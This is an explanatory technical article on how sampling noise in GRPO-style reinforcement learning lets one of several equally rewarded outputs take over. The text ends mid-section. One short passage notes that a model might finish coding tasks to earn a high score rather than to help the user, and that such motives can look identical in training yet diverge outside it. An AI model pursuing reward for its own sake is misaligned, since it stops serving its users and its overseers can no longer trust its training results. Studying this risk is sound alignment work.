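# How chance in finite batches picks a winner among equally good outputs in on-policy reinforcement learning

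## Policy gradients when several outputs are equally good

In reinforcement learning, a model produces outputs, a reward function scores each output, and an update makes the high-scoring outputs more likely. Developers of language models use it widely for mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answer. *Tulu 3* (2024), the report on a family of openly released models, introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) for this kind of training, in which an automatic checker gives each output a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.

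Many problems have several right answers, or several ways to reach the one right answer, and all of these earn the same reward. Yet after training, the model often produces the same output nearly every time. Two training runs can favor different outputs even if they differ only in their random seed, the number that determines the computer's random draws.

### The policy and its reward

Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, built a toy environment that serves here as the running example. It has 20 possible outputs, and three of them, y₁, y₂ and y₃, are correct. The policy is the probability distribution from which the model draws its output for a given prompt. In the example it is a softmax policy: each output j has an adjustable number z_j, its logit, and its probability is

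π_j = exp(z_j) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_20)).

Raising one output's logit raises its probability and lowers the probabilities of all the others, in proportion to their current values. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose all 20 logits start out equal, so each output has probability 0.05.

The correct mass, p, is the total probability of the correct outputs, which starts at 0.15 here. A correct output earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, so the policy's expected reward is π₁ + π₂ + π₃ = p.

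A real language model differs from the toy model in two ways that matter later. First, it writes one token at a time and the number of possible texts is astronomical, so Lochab and colleagues let each yᵢ stand for a cluster of solutions with the same reasoning strategy. Second, its logits depend on shared parameters, so an update that changes one output's logit also changes others, a coupling the toy model leaves out.

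### From the policy gradient to the advantage

Training climbs the gradient of expected reward, the direction in which small changes to the logits raise it fastest. Computing that gradient exactly would mean summing over every possible output. The way round this is an identity from calculus, ∇π = π ∇log π, which turns the sum into an average over the policy's own outputs:

∇(expected reward) = average of R(y) · ∇log π(y), with y drawn from the policy.

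This is the policy gradient, and a few samples are enough to estimate it. Training is on-policy when those samples come from the current policy. *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (Mei, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) restates the standard result that the estimate is unbiased even from a single sample, meaning that its average over all possible draws equals the true gradient. The estimate from any one draw can still be far from the true gradient.

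*Logit Dynamics in Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Li, 2025) writes out the estimate for a softmax. Suppose the model draws output c, and the push on that sample has size A. With learning rate η, the logit of c changes by ηA(1 − π_c), and the logit of every other output o changes by −ηAπ_o. The changes sum to zero. In the running example, drawing y₁ with a push of 1 raises its logit by 0.95η and lowers each of the other 19 by 0.05η, including those of y₂ and y₃, which are just as correct as y₁.

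The push could be the reward itself, but it works better to first subtract a reference level of reward, called the baseline. The difference is the advantage. Subtracting a constant changes the noise in the update but not its average, because the average of ∇log π over the policy's own outputs is the gradient of their total probability. That total is always 1, so its gradient is zero. *When Right Meets Wrong* (Li, Lan and Qi, 2026) derives the policy's expected reward as the baseline that minimises variance when the samples are on-policy. With that baseline, wrong outputs get a negative advantage, whereas their raw reward of 0 would give them no push.

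### One GRPO update, step by step

In practice the expected reward is unknown. Proximal Policy Optimization, an older method, trains a second network to estimate it. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which appeared with the DeepSeekMath model in 2024, instead draws a group of outputs for the same prompt and compares them with one another, so it doesn't need the second network. *OR Else* (2026) recounts that DeepSeek-R1 later applied GRPO at larger scale.

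Suppose a model samples a group of K = 8 outputs, the size Lochab and colleagues used when they trained language models. It draws y₁ twice, y₂ once, y₃ not at all, and five different wrong outputs once each. The n = 3 correct samples get a reward of 1, and the five wrong ones get 0.

The mean reward of the group is n/K. The variance of n ones and K − n zeros is (n/K)(1 − n/K), so the standard deviation is √(n(K − n))/K. GRPO takes each reward, subtracts the group mean and divides by the group's standard deviation. For a correct sample this gives

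A⁺ = (1 − n/K) · K/√(n(K − n)) = √((K − n)/n),

and for a wrong one A⁻ = −√(n/(K − n)). Here A⁺ is 1.29 and A⁻ is −0.77. Every correct sample in the group gets the same A⁺, whichever correct output it is.

It remains to add up the pushes on each logit. By the softmax rule, each sample moves logit j by −ηπ_j times that sample's advantage, plus η times the advantage if the sample is output j itself. Over the whole group the first part cancels, because the advantages sum to zero: the correct samples contribute √(n(K − n)) in total and the wrong ones the same amount with a minus sign. What is left is

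change in z_j = η · A · N_j,

where N_j, the count, is the number of times output j appears in the group, and A is A⁺ or A⁻. (Some versions average over the group instead of summing, which only rescales η.) With η = 0.1 the update looks like this:

| Output | Count | Change in logit | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| y₁ (correct) | 2 | +0.258 | 0.0500 | 0.0645 |
| y₂ (correct) | 1 | +0.129 | 0.0500 | 0.0567 |
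| y₃ (correct) | 0 | 0 | 0.0500 | 0.0499 |
| each of 5 sampled wrong outputs | 1 | −0.077 | 0.0500 | 0.0461 |
| each of 12 unsampled wrong outputs | 0 | 0 | 0.0500 | 0.0499 |

The step raised the total probability of the correct outputs from 0.150 to 0.171. It also left the three correct outputs with different probabilities, only because they happened to be sampled different numbers of times. The step had the same effect on y₃, which was not sampled, as on an unsampled wrong output.

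The size of A⁺ depends heavily on how many samples are correct. In a group of eight, it is 2.65 when one sample is correct, 1 when half are and 0.38 when seven are. If all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero. The standard deviation is also zero, so implementations keep the denominator slightly above zero to avoid dividing zero by zero. A prompt therefore contributes to the gradient only when its group contains both correct and wrong outputs, a point that *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) develops at length. At the starting policy of the example, 27% of groups contain no correct output and change nothing. Once p reaches 0.95, 66% of groups are entirely correct and also change nothing, however unevenly the correct outputs share the probability.

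To reuse a batch for several gradient steps, full GRPO also multiplies each advantage by the ratio of the output's current probability to its probability when it was sampled, and it clips that ratio to limit how far the policy can move. With a single gradient step per batch, the ratio is 1 and nothing is clipped. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) takes one step per batch and also skips the division by the standard deviation, so A⁺ becomes 1 − n/K. These choices change how strongly a group counts but not the sign of each push. *Policy Improvement Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows by derivation that, with right-or-wrong rewards and no clipping, the average GRPO update is the plain policy gradient times a factor that depends on the success probability, so the average direction is also unchanged.

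### Why the objective is indifferent

The expected reward p is the sum of the probabilities of the correct outputs, so it doesn't depend on how probability is divided among them. If y₁, y₂ and y₃ are the correct outputs, p is 1 for a policy that always gives y₁, for one that gives each a third of the time, and for one that gives them with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Lochab and colleagues prove that every policy that puts all its probability on correct outputs is a stationary point of the RLVR objective, a point where the gradient gives no direction of improvement. No policy can score above 1, and each of these policies scores exactly 1, so they are all global maxima.

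The same is true when the correct outputs have a lower total probability. A policy with 0.15 on y₁ and nothing on y₂ or y₃ has the same expected reward as the starting policy, which has 0.05 on each. GRPO also has no built-in preference among correct outputs, since A⁺ depends on how many samples were correct, not on which ones.

This result concerns only the score of a policy, not the path that training takes towards it. Two policies with the same p can have different gradients, so the updates may still affect y₁ and y₂ differently while p is rising. Most of the disagreement in this literature is about whether they do. General convergence theory does not settle this question. Mei and colleagues prove that the single-sample version of the algorithm converges to a best output, but their proof assumes that no two outputs have the same average reward. They offer only intuition for the case with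 ties.

### Share, gap, tie and collapse

The share q of a correct output is its probability divided by the correct mass p. Shares describe how p is divided among the correct outputs, separately from how large p is. In the worked update, the shares of y₁, y₂ and y₃ went from one third each to 0.38, 0.33 and 0.29.

The gap g between two correct outputs is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. For a softmax, it is the difference between their logits. A gap of 4.6 means that one output is about a hundred times as likely as the other. At a tie, equally rewarded outputs have exactly equal probability, so the gap is zero. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar (2026) use this log-ratio as their main diagnostic in *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off*. It is convenient because it stays the same when a rise in p multiplies both outputs' probabilities by the same factor. One GRPO update of the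 toy policy changes the gap between y₁ and y₂ by ηA⁺(N₁ − N₂). The example started at a tie, and after one update this gap was 0.13.

Collapse occurs when nearly all the probability on correct outputs concentrates on one or a few of them. This can happen without lowering the reward, and the usual training curve does not show it because it plots average reward.

Researchers often look for collapse through pass@k, the fraction of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) introduces the usual estimate, which is to draw more than k answers to a problem, count the correct ones, and compute the chance that a random k of them would include at least one correct answer. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) reports that as RLVR training proceeds, pass@1 rises while pass@256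 falls, so the original model can solve some problems in 256 tries that the trained model cannot.

Pass@k measures coverage over distinct correct solutions only indirectly, though Lochab and colleagues treat it as a measure of that coverage. On a single problem, the chance of at least one success in k tries is 1 − (1 − p)^k, which depends on p but not on the shares. A policy that has collapsed onto y₁ with p = 1 therefore passes every time. When pass@k falls, the correct mass has shrunk on some problems. Collapse can cause this, for instance when the strategy the policy settled on for the training problems fails on others.

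### Why the winner matters

Which correct output wins makes no difference to someone who asks once under training conditions, but it matters when conditions change. If a change disables any one of the three correct outputs, an evenly spread policy keeps two thirds of its probability on correct outputs, while a collapsed policy may keep none. Lochab and colleagues prove that the even spread is the unique best protection against this kind of loss. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar argue similarly for keeping several reasoning strategies, since any single template will eventually be applied to a problem it does not fit.

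Even if diversity has no value in itself, there is a safety concern, because the equally rewarded alternatives might be motives. A model could complete coding tasks to help the user or to get a high score, and the reward would be the same. In the simulations in *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics*, a post from the alignment research group Geodesic, runs that ended with different motives had indistinguishable success curves in training but behaved differently outside it.

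Researchers have offered three explanations for how one of several equally rewarded outputs comes to dominate. Lochab and colleagues and Geodesic argue that the update rule amplifies any gap between the outputs' probabilities, so a small lead keeps growing. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar argue that under GRPO the average update doesn't change the gap, and that sampling noise alone makes the probabilities drift until one output, or a small subset, has nearly all of the total. The third explanation is that the starting policy already favoured the eventual winner. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* supports this explanation with its finding that the reasoning paths of RLVR-trained models were all present in their base models.

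## How a finite batch produces unequal counts

Suppose training starts with y₁, y₂ and y₃ equally probable. Swapping the labels of any two would not change which groups the model is likely to draw or the rewards it gets. The average update therefore moves their logits by the same amount, so a training run that followed the average update exactly would keep them equally probable.

The same symmetry appears in work on models rewarded for agreeing with their own majority answer. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (Hwang and Hwang, 2026) finds that under exact gradients, a policy with one leading answer and equal probability on all the others keeps that form. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) notes that without noise, a set of problems whose preferred answers balance one another would stay balanced.

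So the first inequality must come from sampling. Lochab and colleagues agree with Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar on this point, and they disagree only about what follows. Lochab and colleagues argue for amplification, while Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar argue for random drift. The third explanation depends less on sampling because it starts from a policy that already gives the outputs unequal probabilities, but the counts are just as noisy in that case.

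### Counts at a tie

The simplest case is a group in which all K samples are correct and each of the m correct outputs is equally likely. The counts N₁, …, N_m then follow a multinomial distribution, like the results of rolling a fair m-sided die K times. There are m^K equally likely sequences of draws. If K is a multiple of m, K!/((K/m)!)^m of those sequences contain every output exactly K/m times, so

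P(all counts equal) = K! / ((K/m)!)^m / m^K.

If six samples are drawn from three equally likely correct outputs, 90 of the 729 possible sequences contain each output exactly twice, so the probability of an even split is 0.12. With two equally likely correct outputs, the probability is 0.27 for eight samples (70 of 256 sequences) and 0.10 for 64 samples. Eight samples can't divide evenly among three outputs.

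In larger groups, exact ties are rarer, but the difference between the counts is typically a smaller share of the group. With two correct outputs, each sample changes N₁ − N₂ by +1 or −1, so the standard deviation of the difference is √K. That is 2.8 for eight samples, or 35% of the group, and 8 for 64 samples, or 12.5%. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) gives the general result that the gap between observed frequencies and true probabilities shrinks as 1/√K, and compares this gap to genetic drift, the chance variation in gene frequencies from one generation to the next. The noise term in Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar's model shrinks with batch size in the same way.

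When some samples are wrong, the calculation applies to the n correct ones. In the running example, where p = 0.15 and K = 8, 27% of groups contain no correct output. Another 2% contain all three correct outputs equally often, nearly always once each. In the remaining 71%, the counts are unequal.

### From counts to a push on the gap

The next step is to work out how far an unequal count moves the gap. In the GRPO update worked through earlier, a correct output's logit rose by ηA⁺N_j, because the other terms cancel when the group's advantages sum to zero. Averaging the update over the group instead of summing it divides this by K, so for two correct outputs

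change in g = (η/K) · A⁺ · (N₁ − N₂).

*Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) uses this same cancellation in a proof about collapse. In *When Sharpening Becomes Collapse*, Fan, Han and colleagues (2026) derive the same form differently. They add a penalty of strength β for moving away from a reference policy and solve for the best policy for the particular batch drawn. That policy multiplies each output's reference probability by exp(N_jA/(βK)) and rescales, so the gap between two correct outputs moves by A⁺(N₁ − N₂)/(βK). This is the formula above with 1/β in place of η, although a single gradient step moves only part of the way to that policy. In their infinite-sample version, every correct output gets the same factor, so the ratios between correct outputs don't change.

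For a worked case, let η = 0.1 and K = 8, and suppose four samples are correct, three of them y₁ and one y₂. Half the group is correct, so A⁺ is 1. The gap moves by (0.1/8) × 1 × 2 = 0.025, which makes y₁ about 2.5% more likely than y₂. (The earlier worked update, with counts of 2 and 1, moved the gap by 0.13 because it summed over the group. Averaged, it would have moved it by 0.016.)

The typical size of a push depends on how many samples are correct. At a tie, each correct sample raises N₁ − N₂ by 1 with probability 1/m, lowers it by 1 with probability 1/m, and otherwise leaves it alone. That contributes a variance of 2/m per sample, or 2n/m for all n. Multiplying by (η/K)² and by the square of A⁺, which is (K − n)/n, makes the factor n cancel:

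variance of the change in g, given n ≥ 1 correct samples = 2η²(K − n)/(mK²).

The table gives the corresponding standard deviations for η = 0.1, K = 8 and m = 3.

| Correct samples (n) | A⁺ | Standard deviation of N₁ − N₂ | Standard deviation of the push on g |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.65 | 0.82 | 0.027 |
| 2 | 1.73 | 1.15 | 0.025 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.63 | 0.020 |
| 6 | 0.58 | 2.00 | 0.014 |
| 7 | 0.38 | 2.16 | 0.010 |
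| 8 | 0 | 2.31 | 0 |

As n rises, the counts become more uneven, but GRPO gives the unevenness less weight, and the second effect is larger. The noisiest groups are therefore those with a single correct sample, where one chance draw of y₁ moves its gap over y₂ by 0.033. *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (2026) likewise observes that when successes are rare, their contribution to the overall GRPO update comes from very few samples, often just one.

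When every sample is correct, the baseline makes the push exactly zero. If the raw reward were used as the advantage instead, A⁺ would be 1 in every group, the variance at a tie would be 2η²n/(mK²), and the push would be largest in all-correct groups.

Averaging over the possible values of n gives the variance of a push before the group is drawn:

2η²(1 − p)[1 − (1 − p)^(K−1)]/(mK).

In the running example, the standard deviation is 0.022 at the start. If the tie lasted until p reached 0.95, the standard deviation would be 0.006. The factor 1 − p matters for any model of the noise. *Rate or Fate?* assumes that the advantage changes the size of the sampling noise only by a factor of order one. That is reasonable in the middle of training, but under GRPO that factor goes to zero as the wrong outputs disappear, even though the counts of the correct outputs remain just as noisy.

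### Proposition A.1 and the missing wrong outputs

In Proposition A.1, in an appendix, Lochab and colleagues prove that if the policy gives each of the m correct outputs probability 1/m, the counts are unequal with positive probability for any finite K. Their proof is the multinomial calculation. Equal counts are impossible if K is not a multiple of m, and otherwise they have the probability given above, which is less than 1. They add that over repeated independent batches the chance of never seeing an imbalance is zero, and conclude that symmetry breaks almost surely over training.

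The claim about the counts is right, but the conclusion about training does not follow under GRPO. If each of the m correct outputs has probability 1/m, the policy never produces a wrong one, so every group is entirely correct, every advantage is zero, and the policy does not change. Even a group made up of eight copies of y₁ would leave the m outputs equally likely. Lochab and colleagues state both facts needed to see this. Their first theorem shows that this policy is a stationary point, and in a later appendix on entropy bonuses they note that all-correct groups get zero advantages.

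A small repair is to assume that each of the m ≥ 2 correct outputs has probability p/m, with p strictly between 0 and 1, and that the group has at least two samples. A group can then contain exactly one correct sample, which always breaks the tie because one correct output has a count of 1 and the others have 0. The tie also eventually breaks with probability 1. All-correct and all-wrong groups leave the policy unchanged, so a mixed group arrives at some point, and the chance that a mixed group has unequal counts stays above a fixed minimum however large p has become. Lochab and colleagues' toy experiments already satisfy the repaired condition because every wrong output starts with a small probability.

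The repair changes how quickly ties break. An imbalance among correct outputs has an effect only if the same group also contains a wrong one. *Where Groups Split* (2026) gives the probability that a group is all correct or all wrong as p^K + (1 − p)^K. For groups of eight, *DRIFT* (2026) calculates that at least 83.2% are mixed when p is between 0.2 and 0.8. At p = 0.99, only about 8% are mixed. A policy that reached high accuracy with its correct outputs still tied would therefore keep the tie for a long time, and any pushes away from it would be small, since most mixed groups would contain a single wrong sample.

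*Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* makes the same omission in its attempted proof of a stronger result, that GRPO with several correct outputs and one wrong one ends on a single correct output with probability 1. The proof needs a lower bound on the average squared push that holds as long as no output dominates. The derivation of that bound considers only mixed groups and never multiplies by the probability that a group is mixed. That probability goes to zero as the wrong output disappears, so the bound fails. The theorem may still be true, but this proof doesn't show that one output takes over before the pushes die out.

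### Why the first batch doesn't settle the winner

Lochab and colleagues tested their account by starting the toy policy at a tie and training it for 300 steps with each of five random seeds. The policy collapsed every time, onto y₁ in three runs, y₂ in one and y₃ in one. Five runs are too few to show that the three outputs had equal chances, but they do show that changing only the seed can change the winner.

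The paper also makes the stronger claim that GRPO amplifies "whichever token happened to be over-represented in the first batch." The list of winners can't support this, because it would look the same if the tenth or fiftieth batch had been decisive. The claim is also unlikely because a single push has such a small effect. If y₁ and y₂ are the only correct outputs in the worked case, a push of 0.025 leaves y₁ with 50.6% of the probability mass on correct outputs and y₂ with 49.4%. If the next group also has four correct samples, y₁ outnumbers y₂ 32% of the time and y₂ outnumbers y₁ 30% of the time. A 3 to 1 split in favour of y₂ would cancel the first push.

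The early pushes add up, so the first one alone has little effect on which output ends up ahead. Suppose that 100 pushes are independent and normally distributed with the same variance, and that the gap has no effect on later pushes. The first push then accounts for 1% of the variance of the final gap, and the output that is ahead after one update is also ahead after 100 in only 53% of runs. If the gap also grew by 1% at each update, as it might under amplification, the earliest pushes would count for more because they would have the most time to grow, but the figure would rise only to about 55%.

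Ding does this calculation more carefully for many problems drifting together towards one answer under a majority-vote reward. The growth time is the number of updates a small imbalance takes to grow by a factor of about 2.7. Noise that enters within the first growth time is amplified almost fully, and later noise is amplified less, so the collapse effectively starts from the noise accumulated over that whole period. For the invented 1% growth rate, the period would be about 100 updates, and the accumulated noise would be about ten times the standard deviation of one push. Ding's reward differs from a fixed checker because it depends on what the model currently prefers, but the argument about accumulation assumes only small independent pushes and steady growth.

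In a toy experiment, Fan and colleagues trained a small softmax classifier on one input, a Persian cat, for which both "Cat" and "Persian" earned full reward. They ran it for 500 steps with several group sizes, and it always ended on one of the two labels. The winning label was random, which they attribute to early sampling noise in general, without singling out the first batch. Collapse was fastest with raw rewards, slower with the group mean subtracted, and slowest with full normalisation. The order of the first two is what one would expect from the variance formulas, although the speed of collapse also depends on how a gap between the labels changes once it exists.

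Larger groups delayed the collapse in these runs but did not prevent it. They make each push smaller without removing it, and if a gap grows exponentially, starting from a smaller gap delays it only a little. In Ding's model, averaging each update over more problems has the same limited effect, because the number of training problems at which collapse sets in rises only with the logarithm of the batch size.

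## The view that a small lead grows by itself

Chance gives one correct output a small lead over the others. According to the amplification account, that lead grows without further luck. The leading output appears more often in the next group, so it receives more of the update, and its probability rises further. Lochab and colleagues state this argument as two theorems. Geodesic reaches the same conclusion in a different way, as do Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) in *G2RPO*.

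### From more samples to a bigger lead

Theorem 4.2 of Lochab and colleagues gives the average contribution of a correct output y to the GRPO gradient as

A⁺ · K · π(y) · ∇log π(y).

Here K · π(y) is the expected number of copies of y in the group. Every copy gets the same advantage, so an output with twice the probability gets twice the total push on its logit. Theorem 4.3 subtracts the average change in one logit from the average change in another. For two correct outputs y₁ and y₂,

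average change in g = η · A⁺ · K · (π₁ − π₂),

which is positive whenever y₁ is ahead.

Sampling one output more often than another does not by itself widen the ratio of their probabilities. Lochab and colleagues compare GRPO to a Pólya urn, in which someone draws balls of several colours and then adds balls in proportion to the colours drawn. But in the standard urn, a colour's expected share after a draw equals its share before it. The shares fluctuate and then settle at random values, and no colour need end up with nearly all the balls. The comparison therefore makes the amplification account look weaker than it is. The urn adds to the quantity of each colour, whereas a softmax update adds to the logit, which is the logarithm of the probability up to a constant that all outputs share. Two outputs would keep the same ratio if their logits rose equally, but GRPO on average raises the logit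 of the more probable output by more, so the ratio grows.

Lochab and colleagues also call the log-ratio a submartingale, a process whose expected next value is never below its current value. This is true only while y₁ is ahead. If noise puts y₂ ahead, the average update favours y₂ from then on. The theorem holds if it refers to the size of the gap, which never shrinks on average, whichever output is ahead.

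### How fast the gap grows

The formula in Theorem 4.3 treats A⁺ as a fixed number, although it depends on how many samples are correct. To make the dependence explicit, suppose n of the K samples are correct. The expected counts of y₁ and y₂ are then n times their shares, nq₁ and nq₂. Multiplying their difference by A⁺ = √((K − n)/n) and averaging the update over the group gives

average change in g, given n = η · √((n/K)(1 − n/K)) · (q₁ − q₂).

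In a large group n/K is close to p, so

average change in g ≈ η · √(p(1 − p)) · (q₁ − q₂).

Rad and colleagues, extending a calculation from *Rate or Fate?*, derive the same expression. (They write p for the total probability of wrong outputs, but the square root is the same either way.)

Near a tie among m correct outputs, each share is about 1/m, and q₁ − q₂ is about g/m. The gap then grows in proportion to itself, at the rate

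λ = η√(p(1 − p))/m per update.

The rate peaks at p = 0.5 and falls to zero at p = 0 and p = 1. It is also lower when there are more correct outputs, because each one then has a smaller share and the shares differ by less.

In the running example, with η = 0.1, m = 3 and p = 0.15, λ is 0.012, so a small gap grows by about 1.2% per update. For groups of eight, the exact average is 0.9%, close to the 1% assumed earlier. The approximation is too high because n/K varies around p and groups with no correct sample contribute nothing. The exact rate is 7% below the approximation at p = 0.5 and 46% below it at p = 0.95.

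### Why a tie is unstable

The average update preserves an exact tie, but it enlarges any lead that either output gains, so the tie is unstable.

Rad and colleagues work this out for any number of correct outputs. They treat training as a smooth flow that follows the average update, and find that each share changes at the rate

η√(p(1 − p)) · q_j · (q_j − S),

where S is the sum of the squared shares. An output gains share only if its share is above S. After the worked GRPO update, the shares were 0.38, 0.33 and 0.29, and S was 0.337. On average, then, y₁ would gain share from that point while both y₂ and y₃ lost it, even though y₂ had been drawn once and rewarded.

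They also prove that S never falls along this flow, so an output whose share is below that threshold keeps losing share. If no two correct outputs start with equal shares, the one with the largest share stays ahead, and its share tends to 1. An even split over any two or more correct outputs is also a stationary point, but it is unstable.

These results describe the average update. In a sampled run, noise can still change the order of the outputs while the gaps are small.

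### Why a run can stop short of collapse

Lochab and colleagues describe the divergence as accelerating, with the drift increasing as the leader's advantage in probability widens. This is accurate early in training. Later the factor √(p(1 − p)) shrinks, because wrong outputs are disappearing and a group in which every sample is correct gives GRPO no learning signal. The total amplification is therefore limited, and less of it remains as the policy becomes more accurate.

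The size of the budget follows from comparing two growth rates. Near a tie, the logarithm of the gap grows at η√(p(1 − p)) times 1/m. If the wrong outputs are equally likely and there are M of them, the log-odds of a correct answer, log(p/(1 − p)), grow at the same factor times (1/m + 1/M). Dividing one by the other removes the learning rate and the number of updates, and leaves

gap ∝ (odds of a correct answer)^(M/(M + m)).

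With 3 correct outputs and 17 wrong ones, the exponent is 0.85. As p rises from 0.15 to 0.95, the odds of a correct answer grow about 108-fold, and a small gap grows about 53-fold. Rad and colleagues use a similar comparison in a corollary that bounds how much drift can accumulate before the wrong mass falls to a given level. The bound holds for any split among the outputs.

The table shows the effect of applying the average update repeatedly, starting with y₁ ahead of y₂ and y₃ by a gap of 0.02. That gap is roughly the standard deviation of a single push at the start of the running example. The number of updates assumes groups of eight and η = 0.1.

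| Correct mass p | Gap between y₁ and y₂ | Share of y₁ | Updates so far (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.34 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.35 | 115 |
| 0.95 | 1.07 | 0.59 | 380 |
| 0.99 | 2.6 | 0.87 | 850 |
| 0.999 | 4.8 | 0.98 | 4,400 |

If training stopped after 380 updates, the model would answer correctly 95% of the time, and y₂ and y₃ would each still make up about a fifth of its correct answers. The model would need several thousand more updates to get most of the way to collapse. Accuracy would rise by only five percentage points over those updates, so in practice the run would appear to have stopped changing.

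The outcome is sensitive to the size of the early lead. With a starting gap of 0.2 instead of 0.02, y₁ has 95% of the correct mass by the time p reaches 0.95. Noise accumulated over the first hundred updates can produce a gap of that order, although part of the budget has been used by then. How close a run comes to full collapse therefore depends on early noise, starting accuracy and training length, so the amplification account does not predict full collapse in every run.

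### What the continuous-time proof shows

Geodesic gives a short proof that the ratio between two equally good actions keeps growing. It concerns a softmax policy trained by exact gradient ascent in continuous time, with no sampling and infinitely small steps. The logit of action i then changes at the rate π_i(r_i − r̄), where r_i is the action's reward and r̄ is the policy's current average reward. Suppose actions 1 and 2 both earn the highest reward, r*. Subtracting their rates gives

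rate of change of g = (π₁ − π₂)(r* − r̄).

As long as some worse action remains possible, r̄ is below r* and the second factor is positive. If action 1 starts ahead, the first factor is also positive, so the gap grows. Action 1 could lose its lead only if the gap fell to zero, which can't happen because the gap grows whenever action 1 is ahead. The lead therefore lasts forever, and the ratio strictly increases.

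With right-or-wrong rewards, r* − r̄ equals 1 − p, so the formula becomes p(1 − p)(q₁ − q₂). This is the GRPO result without the division by the standard deviation.

A strictly increasing ratio can climb from 1.1 towards 1.5 without ever reaching 1.5, so the proof that the ratio strictly increases does not show that the leading option ends up with all the weight. Geodesic credits the first proof of the result to Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*. They show that the weight on inferior options vanishes, but list the final split among the best options as an open question.

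Their method comes close to answering it. For each option they track v = exp(−z), which gets smaller as the logit z rises. For options with the highest reward, v falls at the same speed, so the difference c = v₂ − v₁ stays constant and

π₁/π₂ = v₂/v₁ = 1 + c/v₁.

The ratio is unbounded exactly when v₁ goes to zero. The logit changes in a softmax policy gradient sum to zero, so the sum of the logits stays constant. Barzdukas and colleagues prove that v grows without limit for every inferior option, which means that those logits fall without limit. Some top-reward logit must therefore rise without limit. It can only be the leader's, because v never falls below c for an option that started behind. So v₁ goes to zero, the ratio goes to infinity, and a unique leader ends with all the probability.

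The policy reaches that limit only as training time goes to infinity, and the table shows how slowly it gets close. The proof also leaves out sampling, so it cannot be used to predict which output will win a run that starts at or near a tie. Finally, the proof depends on the softmax and on the plain gradient. Barzdukas and colleagues note that under the natural gradient, an alternative update rule, the ratio would not change.

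### Toy runs from an even start

Lochab and colleagues checked each step of the cycle in a larger test that included the five even-start runs described earlier. All five runs collapsed, three onto one correct output and one onto each of two others. Because the policy is a single softmax, they could read every probability directly at every step instead of estimating it from samples. They tracked the counts, the shares, the ratios between correct outputs, and the total correct mass. Each wrong output started with a background weight of 0.01 before normalisation.

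The total probability of correct outputs stayed high in all five even-start runs. Collapse was slower in these runs than in those that began with one correct output ahead, and the output that began ahead won in all of the latter.

Five seeds are too few to estimate frequencies well. If an even start led to collapse only 55% of the time, all five runs would still collapse in about one experiment in twenty. The split among winners is even less informative. If all three outputs had equal chances, a 3–1–1 split would occur 25% of the time, counting every case in which any one output wins three runs. But the observed split, in which y₁ won three, would be about twice as likely if y₁ had a 60% chance and the others 20% each as it would be with equal chances. The symmetry of an even start is better evidence of equal chances than the tally.

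The runs show that collapse doesn't require an initial lead, but not that amplification caused it, since shares that wander at random can also end on an arbitrary output. A sharper test would start many runs at several gap sizes and measure the average change over the next few updates. Amplification would produce an average change of η√(p(1 − p))(q₁ − q₂), slightly less in small groups, while random wandering would produce an average of zero.

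Geodesic ran more simulations in a smaller environment, with two actions that earn the same reward and a third that earns less. It first followed the exact gradient from five starting points, each with a different split of probability between the two good actions. Whichever good action started out more likely came to dominate.

The sampled simulations start with the two good actions equally likely. They use RLOO, which compares each sample's reward with the average reward of the other samples in its group. With one update per batch, RLOO matches GRPO without the division by the standard deviation, up to a constant factor that can be folded into the learning rate. Geodesic ran twenty simulations in each of two settings: large groups with a low learning rate and many steps, and small groups with a high learning rate and fewer steps.

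In both settings, runs from the same starting policy ended with different splits between the two good actions. The final policies varied less with large groups and a low learning rate, where the sampled updates stay closer to the exact gradient. This is because, in the formulas above, amplification over T steps depends on ηT, while the variance of the accumulated pushes scales with η²T/K. If two settings have the same ηT, the one with the smaller η/K amplifies just as strongly, but the random pushes create a smaller gap to amplify. Its wrong outputs can therefore disappear while the two good actions still have fairly similar probabilities.

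The two settings differ in group size, learning rate and number of steps, so the simulations can't show how much each matters. Geodesic interprets the spread as rich-get-richer dynamics, in which early samples steer later learning. The exact-gradient runs support this more directly than the sampled ones, because the leader pulls away even without noise. Geodesic cautions that its toy models don't prove that language models behave the same way, and lists the dependence on the softmax among the things still to be tested.

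## The view that the winner emerges by random drift alone

One output can take over even if a lead never grows on average. The standard example comes from population genetics. In a small population, a gene variant that doesn't affect survival becomes more common in some generations and rarer in others, purely by chance, until either every individual carries it or none does. After that, its frequency can't change. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar argue that equally rewarded outputs behave the same way under GRPO, with noise from finite batches in place of chance in inheritance.

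### The replicator equation

The account starts from an equation of evolutionary game theory. If output i has probability π_i and score φ_i, then

rate of change of π_i = π_i(φ_i − φ̄) − επ_i(log π_i − ℓ),

where φ̄ is the policy's average score and ℓ is its average log-probability.

The first term is the replicator term. An output that scores above average grows, and its percentage growth rate is the amount by which it exceeds the average. The second term comes from an entropy bonus of strength ε. It takes probability from common outputs and gives it to rare ones. Dividing the equation by π_i and subtracting it for two outputs gives

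rate of change of g = (φ₁ − φ₂) − εg.

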